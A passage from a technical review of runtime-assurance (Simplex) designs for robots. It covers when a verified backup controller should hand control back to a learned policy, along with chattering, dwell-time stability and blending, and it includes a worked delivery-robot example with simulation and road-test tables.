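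- If the backup was driving and the state meets the return condition, the network takes over.
- Otherwise, the same controller continues.

The monitor evaluates the takeover condition only if the network was already in control, so the network's first command after it regains control reaches the motors unchecked. To close this gap, Phan and colleagues require that the return condition be true only in states where no possible command would make the takeover condition true.

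The rover's return condition meets this requirement. The shortest sensor reading must be at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres.

The first term is the distance the rover covers in five periods at top speed. The others are the required clearance, the braking distance from top speed and the allowance for obstacles between two sensors. After five periods of the worst possible driving, the rover still has 0.41 m left, enough to brake from top speed. Any first command is therefore safe, and the network keeps control for at least half a second. At top speed, the backup takes over when the rover would have less than 0.41 m left in the next state, so the two thresholds are 0.4 m apart.

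For their other two case studies, an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues simulate the network with T = 10. The simulation starts with the network's command in the present state, so it covers the first command after the switch only if the network issues that same command again. They say that the architecture also supports policies that choose commands at random. With such a policy, the simulated command might be safe and the one actually issued unsafe. Their appendix describes the pendulum's test as a search for safety violations instead of takeovers. Taken literally, this test is too weak, because a pendulum can be within its limits but already beyond recovery.

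They also give a general formula for the margin. The monitor returns control in state s if

sup d(s, s′) > ε,

where s′ ranges over all states in which the network would trigger a takeover, d measures the distance between two states and ε is the margin. The supremum gives the distance to the farthest such state, but the argument needs the nearest, so the formula should have an infimum. As printed, it would return control to a rover on the point of hitting one obstacle, provided that the network would also trigger a takeover at another obstacle farther away. Phan and colleagues print the same formula in the conference version. The error doesn't affect the rover, which uses the 0.81 m test.

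They state that the choice of return condition does not affect safety. That is true only if the condition meets their requirement, and in some later designs it doesn't. Damare and colleagues say the same of their own return condition, and their monitor doesn't check the first returned command either. Suppose the rover uses their rule with m = 2 and braking as its backup, and is moving at 0.45 m/s with the wall 0.365 m away. The rover's barrier function stays constant under full braking, so if the monitor measures the function's rate of change under the backup's command, any positive value of the function is enough. The distance and the speed are also far enough from their limits. The policy regains control and accelerates towards the wall for one period. The backup takes over again at the next check, but the rover stops 0.196 m from the wall, closer than the required 0.2 m.

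The algorithm in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* also sends the learned policy's first command after it regains control to the motors without checking the takeover condition. This is safe only if α leaves enough room for the largest change possible in one period. That paper's robot can turn at 6.5 radians per second, so in a period of, say, 50 milliseconds, its heading could change by about 19 degrees. All these designs could avoid the problem by checking the takeover condition in every period, including the one in which the learned policy regains control.

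A wide margin also keeps the backup in control for longer. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions, and the backup took over in 456 runs. In those runs it drove for a total of 70,974 periods, or about 15.6 seconds per run, longer than the average trip of about 14 seconds. The backup picks its new heading at random and must get 0.81 m away from everything before the network can drive again. In a passage with 0.6 m of room on each side, the network can drive at top speed, but if the backup takes over there, it must leave the passage before it can return control.

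### Retraining the policy while the backup drives

If the network regains control unchanged, it may repeat the mistake that led to the takeover. The Neural Simplex Architecture therefore retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, but they don't reach the motors. For each command, the retraining module simulates one period and computes a reward. A command that would trigger a takeover scores −20,000, and one that reaches the target scores 10,000. Any other command gets a small penalty that grows with the distance to the target. The module adds these samples to the pool from the initial training, so it can begin updating the network at once.

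The module never trains the network on the backup's own commands, because Phan and colleagues expected that to teach the network to imitate the backup and perform worse. They also compared two ways of training a controller for the pendulum. In one, the backup's command replaced every unrecoverable command and served as the training sample. In the other, the unrecoverable command itself became a sample, with a penalty, and the run ended safely. They tested the networks without a monitor from 1,000 starting states. The networks trained with penalties never issued an unrecoverable command, while those trained on corrected commands issued one in every run, after about 15 periods on average, presumably because they had never learned the consequences of their own mistakes.

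For the rover, they compared the network before and after online retraining, again without a monitor and from the same 1,000 starting states. They also continued the initial training for comparison.

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates | After 3 million more updates of initial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 | 78 |
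| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 | 43 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 | 879 |

Online retraining worked much better than extending the initial training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the samples, since initial training starts from random positions while online retraining concentrates on states near the takeover boundary. Retraining also used more data than the number of updates suggests, because the module collected a sample in every period of the 10,000 runs, probably more than a million in all, but ran updates only while the backup controller was in control. The obstacles were in the same places in training, retraining and testing, so the gain may be smaller with a different obstacle layout. Even the best network issued an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs the monitor.

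The improvement was also not steady. After 20,000 updates, fewer runs triggered a takeover, but more ran out of time and the average score was lower than before retraining. A monitor that returned control at that point would have handed it to a policy that was safer but drove worse.

The artificial pancreas improved more, but its controller started out worse. Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early to imitate a controller trained on the wrong patient data, then ran the system 10,000 times. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the rest. In the test without a monitor, the number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 1,000 out of 1,000 to none, and the average score rose from 824 to 2,402. They report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, since each should have led to at least one update. The pendulum's network was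 also undertrained, and its runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 976 to none after 4,477 updates.

Damare and colleagues tried both kinds of sample on their microgrid and found them about equally good. One kind used the backup's commands and the states that followed, and the other used simulations of the network's commands. They prefer the first because it needs no model. This does not contradict the pendulum experiment, because they also add to the pool the command that caused the takeover, with its penalty.

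Later systems rely more on the backup to teach the policy. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a model-based controller takes over when the learning policy becomes unsafe, and its commands correct what the policy learns. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) stores the manoeuvres in which the backup successfully brings the robot from the safety boundary back to a secure region, and trains the policy on them. *Real-DRL* (2025) keeps the teacher's experience and the policy's own in separate pools and draws training samples from both. Control returns to the policy once the teacher has brought the machine back to the region where the policy may learn by itself.

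Retraining leaves the safety proof intact, but it can affect the return condition. A monitor that simulates the policy must simulate the updated version, and updates must stop before that version takes control. The Neural Simplex Architecture satisfies this because it updates the network only while the backup is in control. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy, so logs should record proposed and executed commands separately. It also calls for testing detection errors, response delays and recovery together whenever engineers change the policy, the monitor or the backup. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) restricts updates more than Neural Simplex does. It allows them only between runs, adds recovery skills without changing the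 original controller, and requires each update to preserve what the combined controller could already do.

### Safe and stuck

Suppose the rover's backup only brakes. The monitor intervenes as late as it safely can, so full braking may leave the rover at rest 0.21 m from a wall. It can safely stay there indefinitely, but SOTER's return rule lets the policy drive again only when the rover is at least 0.274 m away, and the backup cannot move it the remaining 0.064 m. Under the Neural Simplex margin, the rover would have to be 0.6 m farther from the wall.

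This can still happen with SOTER's earlier takeover. If the policy accelerates for one period after the last successful check and the backup's first command arrives a full period late, the rover again stops at 0.21 m. SOTER's liveness condition excludes such a backup, but a designer who proves only safety won't notice the problem.

A return condition that takes the policy's behaviour into account may also never be met. Suppose the target is behind the wall and the policy always accelerates straight towards it. The rover is not moving, so the policy receives the same input in every period. A deterministic policy will therefore propose the same command each time, and the monitor will reject it.

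One remedy is a backup that moves away, as the rover's actual backup does once it has stopped. It picks headings at random, so if one leads nowhere, it tries another. A delivery van can't turn on the spot like this disc-shaped rover, so it would have to reverse, and it would need rear sensors to do so safely. The robot must also be able to reach a position where the return rule is met. In a long corridor with 0.5 m of room on each side, no position satisfies the 0.81 m rule, and the backup would wander until it happened to leave. SOTER's rule would allow a return in the middle of that corridor. A designer can look for such traps by listing the places where the backup can stop and checking that it can reach a return state from each one.

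If the policy drives straight back to the same wall after the robot moves away, the robot needs a new plan. On Desai and colleagues' drone, the planner could mark the blocked stretch after a takeover and route the drone around it. The rover's network has no planner and steers directly for its target, so it would need a temporary target to one side. A designer could add a counter that triggers replanning after, for example, three takeovers in the same place.

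The last resort is to ask a person. The backup has to keep the robot safe until the person responds, which is easy for a rover at rest. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. A timer can alert the operator if the return condition has been false for, say, a minute. The monitor should also check the operator's commands, since a person on a remote link is an unverified controller too. It should check them one at a time, because the stuck rover's command to drive straight away from the wall passes a fresh check at 0.21 m, while SOTER's return rule would still refuse the operator control.

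### The handover itself

The policy may be poorly prepared to take control when the return condition becomes true. Many policies have a memory, such as the internal state of a recurrent neural network or a record of the last few camera images. If the policy was suspended during the backup's manoeuvre, this memory describes the situation before the takeover. In SOTER, the policy keeps running and updating its memory while the monitor blocks its output. This prevents stale memory, but the policy may compute new commands as if the robot had carried out the blocked ones. For example, a speed controller may add up the difference between the desired and actual speed over time. If the desired speed is 0.8 m/s and the backup holds the robot still for ten seconds, the sum reaches 8 m, and the controller will command far too much acceleration when it regains control. Engineers can avoid this by resetting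 such sums at the handover and by feeding the policy the commands that the motors actually received.

The first command may also be out of date. Damare and colleagues ran their neural network on an off-campus computer, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the decision period of 3.2 milliseconds, so every command was one period old. When such a network takes over again, its first command is based on the robot's state while the backup was still in control. A monitor that checks this command against the present state can still catch a dangerous one, which is another reason not to skip the check.

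Some policies compute a sequence of commands and carry it out before using new sensor data. If a takeover interrupts the sequence, the remaining commands were computed for a state the robot is no longer in. The robot should discard them, and the policy should compute a new sequence from current sensor data before the monitor evaluates the return condition. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) waits for a sequence to end before it starts to recover a vision-language-action policy from a failure. A backup controller cannot wait that long to take over, because a rover at top speed could travel 0.64 m during a 0.8-second sequence.

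Even with a fresh memory and new commands, the policy may be in a state it rarely or never met in training. A policy trained on smooth trips has little experience of standing still 0.3 m from a wall or hovering 20 m off its route, and it may behave badly enough there to trigger another takeover at once. A return condition that only measures the distance to danger cannot prevent this. Simulating the policy from the present state can reveal the problem, provided that the model is accurate there. The policy can also be trained on such states. The Neural Simplex Architecture collects samples for online retraining in the states where the backup drives. Without online retraining, engineers can record the states at past handovers and use them as starting points for further training. The backup can also keep driving until the robot reaches a state familiar to the policy, though this means more time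 under backup control.

The switch can also jolt the robot. If the rover's backup is braking at 1.6 m/s² and the policy commands full acceleration, the command changes by 3.2 m/s² from one period to the next. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) points out that sudden transitions can make performance inconsistent in sensitive devices such as pacemakers. Its strategy outputs a weighted sum of the two controllers' commands and allows weights between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary Simplex sets one weight to 1 and the other to 0. When control returns to the policy, for example, its weight could rise from 0 to 1 over five periods.

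However, a mixture of two safe commands is not always safe. If the backup steers left around a post and the policy steers right, the average of their commands drives the robot straight into the post. The monitor therefore has to check the mixed command in every period of the transition and send the backup's command alone if the mixture fails the check.

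## Preventing rapid back-and-forth switching

A robot chatters when control rapidly switches back and forth between the learned policy and the backup. This usually happens because the two controllers drive the robot in opposite directions. Suppose a robot's target is behind a wall, the policy drives towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, and the backup drives away from it at the same speed. The monitor uses a single threshold, giving control to the backup when the wall is 0.5 m away or less and to the policy otherwise. If the robot can change its speed instantly and the decision period is 0.1 s, it alternates between 0.55 m and 0.50 m from the wall. Control switches 600 times a minute, and the robot makes no progress towards its target.

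Noise can also cause rapid switching when a robot drives along the edge of the takeover condition, because small errors in the readings move the measured state back and forth across the threshold. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes this problem in optimisation-based safety filters, which switch a constraint on and off when the state fluctuates near the boundary. It says this switching leads to abrupt commands, poorer performance and excessive actuator wear.

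Chattering can keep the robot from settling on its path or at its target, even if either controller alone would bring it there. It does not necessarily make the robot unsafe. SOTER's safety proof, for example, holds for any number of switches.

### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii give an example of this in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026). The state has two numbers, p and q, which behave roughly like a position and a velocity. In each step, p becomes 1.05p + 0.5q and q becomes 1.05q + u, where u is the command. Controller 1 applies u = −(3.20p + 2.58q), and controller 2 applies u = −(0.69p + 0.83q). The system is stable under either controller alone. The table shows the size of the state, √(p² + q²), starting from p = 1 and q = 0.

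| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 only | 1 | 3.37 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Controller 2 only | 1 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Alternating, starting with controller 1 | 1 | 3.37 | 1.51 | 3.97 | 1.78 | 4.70 | 2.11 |

Controller 1 responds to a position error of 1 with a velocity of −3.2 and needs several more steps to remove that velocity. If controller 2 takes over after one step, it removes only part of the velocity before controller 1 returns and adds another burst. The state grows by 18% every two steps, or about 28-fold in 40 steps.

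### How long each turn must last

Switching between stable controllers is harmless if each one drives long enough to undo the growth at the switch. To find out how long that is, give each controller its own Lyapunov function. While a controller drives, its function falls at a rate of at least λ, so after t seconds it is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value. At a switch, the other controller's function takes over, and its value in the same state may be up to μ times larger. A turn of τ seconds therefore multiplies the value by at most μe^(−λτ). This factor is below 1 if

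τ > ln μ / λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 2 per second, the limit is 0.69 s. Each 1 s turn reduces the value by at least 46%. Each 0.5 s turn could increase it by up to 47%, so it could grow almost 50-fold in ten turns. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some systems tolerate faster switching.

Not every turn has to be this long. Suppose the number of switches in any period of length T is at most N₀ + T/τₐ, where τₐ is the average dwell time. The value after a time T is then at most

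μ^N₀ · e^(−(λ − ln μ/τₐ)T)

times its starting value. A burst of N₀ quick switches only adds a constant factor, and the value still shrinks to zero if τₐ > ln μ / λ. If both controllers share one Lyapunov function, μ is 1 and they can switch as often as they like.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, extend this bound to AI systems that choose between controllers while a machine runs. Delays in sensing and computing reduce the effective decay rate from λ to λ − βd, where d is the total delay and β measures the system's sensitivity to it. In their simulated example, λ is 0.609 per second, μ is 2.2 and β is 2.5, so the required average dwell time is 1.30 s without delay. A delay of 0.1 s raises it to 2.2 s, and at about 0.24 s the bound no longer guarantees stability for any dwell time. They report an observed limit without delay of about 1.2 s in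 one passage and 1.35 s in another. A limit of 1.35 s would mean that the constants, which they estimated from the system's matrices, were slightly too optimistic.

For controllers that run in steps, Nakamura and colleagues describe each one by two constants. If nothing disturbs the system, the state after t steps is at most κρᵗ times its initial size, where κ ≥ 1 allows for early growth like controller 1's and ρ < 1 is the decay per step. A turn of τ steps shrinks the state if κρ^τ < 1, which means

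τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 10.4, so each turn must last at least 11 steps. But disturbances add about nine times as much to the bound on the state with turns of 11 steps as with turns of 20.

Their dwell-time filter applies the rule. A learning algorithm proposes one of several stable controllers at each step, and the filter keeps the current one until τ steps have passed since the last switch. For their four test controllers, which include the two in the table, τ is 7. They designed one test so that frequent switching between those two appeared to have a low cost. Without the filter, the state and the costs became much larger. In an ordinary test, removing the filter made little difference.

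The bounds require known constants, but in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) estimate the minimum time for each mode from data while an unknown system runs. They choose these times so that the expected squared size of the state at each switch is at most a set fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. They suggest applying the method to patients changing treatments, where a doctor chooses the next drug and the algorithm decides when to begin it.

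### A timer for the backup, a gap for the policy

The methods of Nakamura, Chekan and their colleagues can postpone any switch, but a Simplex monitor must never postpone a takeover by the backup, only a return to the policy. Suppose the rover's monitor guaranteed the policy 0.69 s of control after every return. The policy regains control 0.81 m from a wall, as in the Neural Simplex Architecture, and drives straight at it at 0.8 m/s. After 0.69 s, the rover is 0.26 m from the wall. It needs 0.2 m to brake, so it stops 0.06 m from the wall instead of at least 0.2 m. Guaranteeing the backup a minimum time in control does not create this risk, because the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

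Hysteresis can guarantee the policy a minimum time in control by separating the two switching thresholds, so that the robot must cover some distance before the backup has to take over. Eslami and Yu prove this for a score that triggers one switch when it rises to h and the opposite switch when it falls to −h. If the score never changes faster than M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between consecutive switches.

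At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover takes at least 0.5 s to cross the 0.40 m gap. The gap would have to be 0.55 m for the policy to stay in control for at least 0.69 s. In front of a wall, the backup stays in control longer than the policy does, because it brakes for half a second and then needs about another second, plus the time to rotate, to drive back to the return distance. Control can therefore go through a full cycle only about once every two seconds. Phan and colleagues report that their systems were not very sensitive to the exact size of the margin, so designers need not tune it finely.

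Hysteresis guarantees a minimum time between switches only if the score changes gradually. If a person steps out from behind a parked van, the distance to the nearest obstacle can drop from 2 m to 0.5 m between two readings. The monitor must then switch to the backup at once, even if the policy regained control one period earlier. Where this happens often, requiring the backup to stay in control for a minimum time limits the switching rate more reliably than a gap between the switching thresholds.

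### What can be proved about an unverified policy

The dwell-time theorem assumes that each controller has a Lyapunov function that decreases while that controller is active. A learned policy usually has no such function, so requiring the backup to run for a minimum time does not by itself prove that the switched robot is stable. The path-tracking design of Jäger and colleagues shows what such a timer can achieve instead.

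Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement about 2 m wide. The backup uses pure pursuit, which steers towards a point on the path 1 m ahead. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, almost 1.2 million runs, and counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 seconds. The 12.45-second timer matches the slowest recovery time from the region they accepted as recoverable. The robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path in those runs. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot can travel 0.05 m in one 0.05 s control period, so they moved the takeover boundary inwards by that distance.

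Even if the policy keeps control for only one period, a full cycle lasts 12.5 seconds, so control switches at most about ten times a minute, however badly the policy drives. If the simulations cover the situation, the robot is also close to the path whenever the policy takes over.

Jäger and colleagues present the timer as an application of dwell-time theory, but they acknowledge that the policy may destabilise the robot, a case the theory doesn't cover. They suggest requiring only a minimum average dwell time, so that the policy can control the robot more of the time, but the theorem for average dwell time also assumes that the policy has a Lyapunov function.

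In Jäger and colleagues' tests on a square track, a deliberately undertrained policy strayed up to 2.75 m from the path on its own and up to 0.94 m with the monitor and backup. With them, the robot met the 1 m requirement but exceeded the 0.681 m from the simulations. The researchers attribute the larger deviation to the sharp corners, which their analysis did not cover. On a smooth curved track, the fully trained policy was almost as fast with the monitor as without it (0.543 and 0.544 m/s), which suggests that the backup rarely took over there.

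Some stability theorems allow one controller to be unstable, but they suit runtime assurance poorly because they require more backup time the longer the policy runs, even if the policy performs well. Suppose the backup's Lyapunov function V falls at a rate of at least λ while the backup is in control and grows at a rate of at most g while the policy is in control. V is then guaranteed to shrink over a full cycle only if the backup runs more than g/λ times as long as the policy. With g = 1 and λ = 2 per second, an hour of perfect control by the policy would have to be followed by more than half an hour of the backup.

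Designers can prove the weaker but more useful property that V never exceeds a limit c, provided the monitor switches to the backup before V exceeds c and returns control to the policy once V has fallen to αc. V might swing between the two levels forever, but the robot stays in the recoverable set. If V grows exponentially at a rate of at most g under the policy, each of the policy's turns lasts at least ln(1/α)/g seconds. With α = 0.8 and g = 1, this is 0.22 s, and the backup needs at most 0.11 s to bring V back down if it shrinks V at a rate of at least λ = 2. A ratio α close to 1 therefore allows several switches a second.

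A later paper from the same group, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaces the 12.45-second timer with a ratio of this kind. It argues that dwell times are unnecessary inside the verified ellipse because one Lyapunov function covers all the changes there. This holds for changes in path curvature while the backup drives, since the function decreases for every curvature, but not for switches to the learned policy, under which the function may increase. This gap did not show in the paper's tests, where the value of α had no systematic effect on tracking.

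The paper's method also lets the robot switch between several backups, and its protection against chattering is sound in this case. The monitor ranks the backups by their longest recovery time and, during a recovery, switches only to one with a shorter time, so with two backups it can switch between them at most once per recovery. It can also delay that switch indefinitely because the current backup is already safe.

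### Limiting returns

None of these rules resolves the conflict between the two controllers. The table shows several of them applied to the robot from the start of this section, whose policy always drives it toward the wall.

| Rule | Switches | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 m | 600 per minute | moves back and forth over 0.05 m |
| Takeover at 0.5 m, return at 0.9 m | 75 per minute | moves back and forth over 0.4 m |
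| The same, with at least 5 s for the backup | 12 per minute | moves back and forth over 2.5 m |
| The same, with at most three returns | 7 in total | stays under the backup |
| Blending between 0.9 m and 0.5 m | none | stops 0.7 m from the wall |

A wider gap between the switching thresholds and a longer minimum time before switching back reduce wear, but the robot still needs a different plan or a better policy to reach its target.

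Limiting how many times control can return to the policy allows a stability proof that assumes nothing about the policy. After the last switch to the backup, only the backup drives, so the robot settles if the backup is stable. The early Simplex designs were the extreme case, since they waited for an engineer after each takeover. However, a good policy may use up its returns on a long trip with many brief obstacles. A designer could instead allow another return only when the robot is, say, 1 m closer to its target than at the previous return. On a 20 m trip, this allows about 20 returns, while a robot stuck at a wall gets no more. This works only if the backup can itself move the robot towards the target, as a slow path follower does.

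Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, also rely on a fallback controller that reaches the goal. At each step, their wrapper chooses between the policy and the fallback using the critic, a network often trained alongside a learned policy to estimate future reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, the combination inherits the fallback's ability to reach the goal and stay there. The policy needs no Lyapunov function, and the wrapper needs no model of the robot. The wrapper does not detect or prevent collisions, so it could supplement a takeover condition but not replace one.

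### Committing to a checked plan

A monitor can also guarantee the policy a minimum time in control by checking that whole period in advance, as gatekeeper does with its committed trajectories. Suppose the rover is at rest, facing a wall. In the worst case, the policy accelerates fully for 0.5 s, so the rover covers 0.2 m and needs another 0.2 m to brake. With 0.21 m of clearance, the monitor can therefore give the policy control for 0.5 s when the rover is 0.61 m from the wall. The fixed margin of 0.81 m guarantees the same half second but assumes the rover is already at top speed.

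The guarantee depends on an accurate forecast, so the monitor still has to take over if an obstacle moves unexpectedly. Committing to a plan also doesn't set a minimum time for the backup to stay in control. After a retreat begins, the next search may find a valid plan and return control within one period. To prevent chattering, a designer can combine committed plans with a short timer on the backup.

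### Blending the two commands

Blending avoids switches by sending the motors a weighted average of both commands. In the table, the backup's weight rises from 0 at 0.9 m to 1 at 0.5 m. At 0.7 m the two commands cancel and the robot stops. This spares the motors the rapid switching, but the robot gets no closer to its target than one that chatters. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists such unintended resting points among its objections to blending. It adds that proving the mixture safe is difficult, and that a designer who needs such a proof may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary.

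A mixture of two controllers can also be unstable even if both are stable. Suppose controller A turns the state (p, q) into (0.5p + 4q, 0.5q) in each step, and controller B turns it into (0.5p, 4p + 0.5q). Either one alone brings the state to zero, after some initial growth. Their average turns it into (0.5p + 2q, 2p + 0.5q), so a state of (1, 1) becomes (2.5, 2.5) after one step and (6.25, 6.25) after two.

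Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that for almost any linear controller and any fixed blending weights, there is a second stable controller that makes the blend unstable. The theorem assumes as many independent commands as state variables. Most moving robots have fewer, because their motors change velocities directly but not positions. With two state variables and one command, the average of two stable linear controllers is always stable. The state diverges when the two controllers of Nakamura and colleagues alternate, but an equal blend of them shrinks it by almost half per step in the long run. This guarantee does not hold for larger systems in general, and a neural network is not a linear controller, so designers can't assume that a blend is stable.

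To address this, Li and colleagues give the policy a weight that starts at 1 and can only fall. The weight falls by at least a fixed amount in every step when the robot is not exactly at its target. They prove that the robot becomes stable if the unknown part of its dynamics is small enough. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, two of four learned policies became unstable when the pole started at a large angle. The combination of policy and model-based controller remained stable, although the controller's assumed mass and length were off by about 50%.

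Their scheme cannot chatter, because the policy's weight never increases. If the weight falls by 0.01 in every 0.1 s step, the policy loses all influence within 10 seconds, even if it drives well. A delivery robot would need a rule for raising the weight again, and that rule would have to be designed as carefully as a return condition.

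## A complete example: a path-following robot from computed region to road test

The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested in 2025 left the backup in control for at least 12.45 seconds after every takeover, and on a square track it was no faster than the backup alone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, published by the same group in October 2026, presents a new design that drops the timer, computes a larger recoverable set and uses two backups. In theory, its monitor needs to predict only one decision period ahead, but in tests on the real robot, only a look-ahead of 15 periods kept the robot within its limit every time.

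### The robot and its backups

The robot carries parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its path. Its state consists of the lateral error, which is its sideways distance from the path, and the heading error, which is the angle between its heading and the path. At 1 m/s with a heading error of 30 degrees, the robot drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s. The heading error also changes when the path bends, at a rate that depends on the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The analysis covers curvatures up to 0.95 per metre in both directions, so the tightest bend has a radius of about 1.05 m.

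Both backups steer towards a point on the path ahead, as the 2025 backup did. They use regulated pure pursuit, which slows the robot when the arc to that point is tight. In the standard version, the distance to the point depends on the robot's speed, which depends on the arc. Jäger and colleagues instead calculate the distance from the curvature of the path. This removes a circular dependency that would have made the bounds in their proof much looser.

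They analysed 24 settings of this controller and chose two. The slow backup drives at up to 1.0 m/s and, on a straight path, aims at a point 1.06 m ahead. The fast backup drives at up to 1.5 m/s and aims 1.26 m ahead. The slow backup can recover from more states, but the fast one has a shorter worst-case recovery time.

### Two offline computations

The first computation finds an ellipse around the zero-error state. Inside it, the backup is contracting at every curvature, which means that any two trajectories approach each other. Jäger and colleagues get candidate shapes for the ellipse by linearising the robot under the backup at several sampled curvatures and solving a Lyapunov equation for each. For each shape, a binary search looks for the largest ellipse that can be verified. The verification uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so one calculation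 covers a box of states and a range of curvatures. If the resulting range is too wide to prove contraction, the program halves the box and tries again, up to 14 times.

The ellipse is much smaller than the set of states from which the backup can recover, so the second computation extends it. It treats each narrow range of curvatures separately, for example 0.85 to 0.95 per metre. Starting with a single cell that contains all states, the program does the following:

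1. It computes every state that the robot could reach from the cell within 3.5 seconds under the backup.
2. It accepts the cell if all these states are within 1 m of the path and if, at some moment, all the states possible at that moment are inside the ellipse. It also records how long the robot takes to get there.
3. Otherwise, it halves the cell and repeats the test on each half, up to a depth of ten.

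The accepted cells form the recoverable set for that range of curvatures. Unlike an ellipse, this set can have any shape. The longest recorded time is the backup's worst-case recovery time.

Step 1 uses Taylor models, which describe the reachable states by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial can follow the curved shape of the reachable set, whereas a box around it would include states the robot can't reach, and this excess would accumulate from step to step. One setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so all 24 would take about 40 hours in sequence.

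### Assembling the region for the road ahead

As the robot drives, the monitor estimates the path curvatures the robot will meet within the backup's worst-case recovery time. It counts a state as recoverable only if the state is in the set computed for each range those curvatures fall in. On a straight stretch the monitor needs only one or two sets, so the learned policy can stray farther from the path than it could if the recoverable region had to account for every possible bend.

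The curvature estimate comes from a circle fitted to the waypoints around a point on the path. A long window of waypoints filters out noise but can underestimate a sharp corner, which makes the region too large. A short window reacts to noise and causes unnecessary takeovers. Jäger and colleagues used five waypoints on each side in their idealised simulation and 30 in the later tests.

They argue that the intersection also covers a path whose curvature changes during the recovery, since each cell has its own proof. But each proof assumes that the curvature stays within a single range until the robot reaches the ellipse. A state may be recoverable in both a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend, but after a second in the left-hand bend, the robot is in a different state, which may not be in the set for the right-hand bend. Nakamura and colleagues give an extreme case with two controllers. Each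 brings the robot back from any state, so the intersection contains every state, yet the robot diverges when the controllers alternate.

To close this gap, a designer could compute the reachable states while letting the curvature change at any time within all the ranges ahead, but the resulting sets would be smaller. The problem does not arise inside the ellipse, because the same ellipse works for every curvature.

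### Three switching rules

The first rule moves control from the policy to a backup. In each 0.05-second period, the monitor predicts the state the policy's command would produce. It checks this state against the regions of both backups, starting with the backup that has the shorter worst-case recovery time. If either region contains the state, the command goes to the motors and the monitor records which backup passed the check. If neither does, the last recorded backup takes over. If the model is exact and the look-ahead is one period, that backup starts from the same state that passed its check.

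The second rule lets the monitor replace a backup with one that has a shorter worst-case recovery time, again after checking the predicted state. Jäger and colleagues add a condition that the proof doesn't need: the robot must already be heading back towards the path. In a typical recovery, the slow backup stops the robot from drifting outwards, and the fast one brings it back.

The third rule returns control to the policy when the active backup's Lyapunov function falls to a fraction α of its value at the edge of the ellipse.

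### Simulation with the same model

The first tests were simulations that used the same equations as the proof. The paths consisted of segments 1 to 4 m long with random curvatures. One of the verified controllers stood in for the learned policy, and its steering was reversed from second 2 to second 5 of each run so that it drove the robot away from the path. The monitor checked one period ahead. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 runs.

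| Backups | Average recovery time (s) | Average lateral error at takeover (m) | Largest lateral error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.82 | 0.406 | 0.982 |
| Fast | 2.34 | 0.392 | 0.964 |
| Both | 2.46 | 0.439 | 0.967 |
| Both, without the heading condition | 2.41 | 0.438 | 0.977 |

The robot never broke the 1 m limit, although it came within 2 cm of it. Many recoveries must have run through a change of curvature, so the gap in the intersection argument led to no violations in these runs. Adding a second backup let the policy stray only 3 to 5 cm farther on average before the monitor intervened. The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because the robot drove at 1.0 m/s in those runs and 1.5 m/s in the rest.

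### Gazebo and the real robot

Jäger and colleagues then moved to Gazebo, a physics simulator for robots, where the wheels slipped, the gyroscope was noisy and the position was updated only once a second. The robot followed a circle of 5 m radius while its steering failed repeatedly. To compensate for the less accurate model, they made the monitor predict farther ahead, assuming that the policy holds its command throughout.

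The tests on the real robot used circles with radii of 5, 2 and 1.1 m, a speed of 1.0 m/s, and 5 to 10 injected faults for each combination of settings. The table gives the largest lateral error in metres over all circles and values of α.

| Look-ahead | Gazebo, slow backup | Gazebo, fast backup | Real robot, slow backup | Real robot, fast backup | Real robot, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 1.94 | 3.28 | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
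| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
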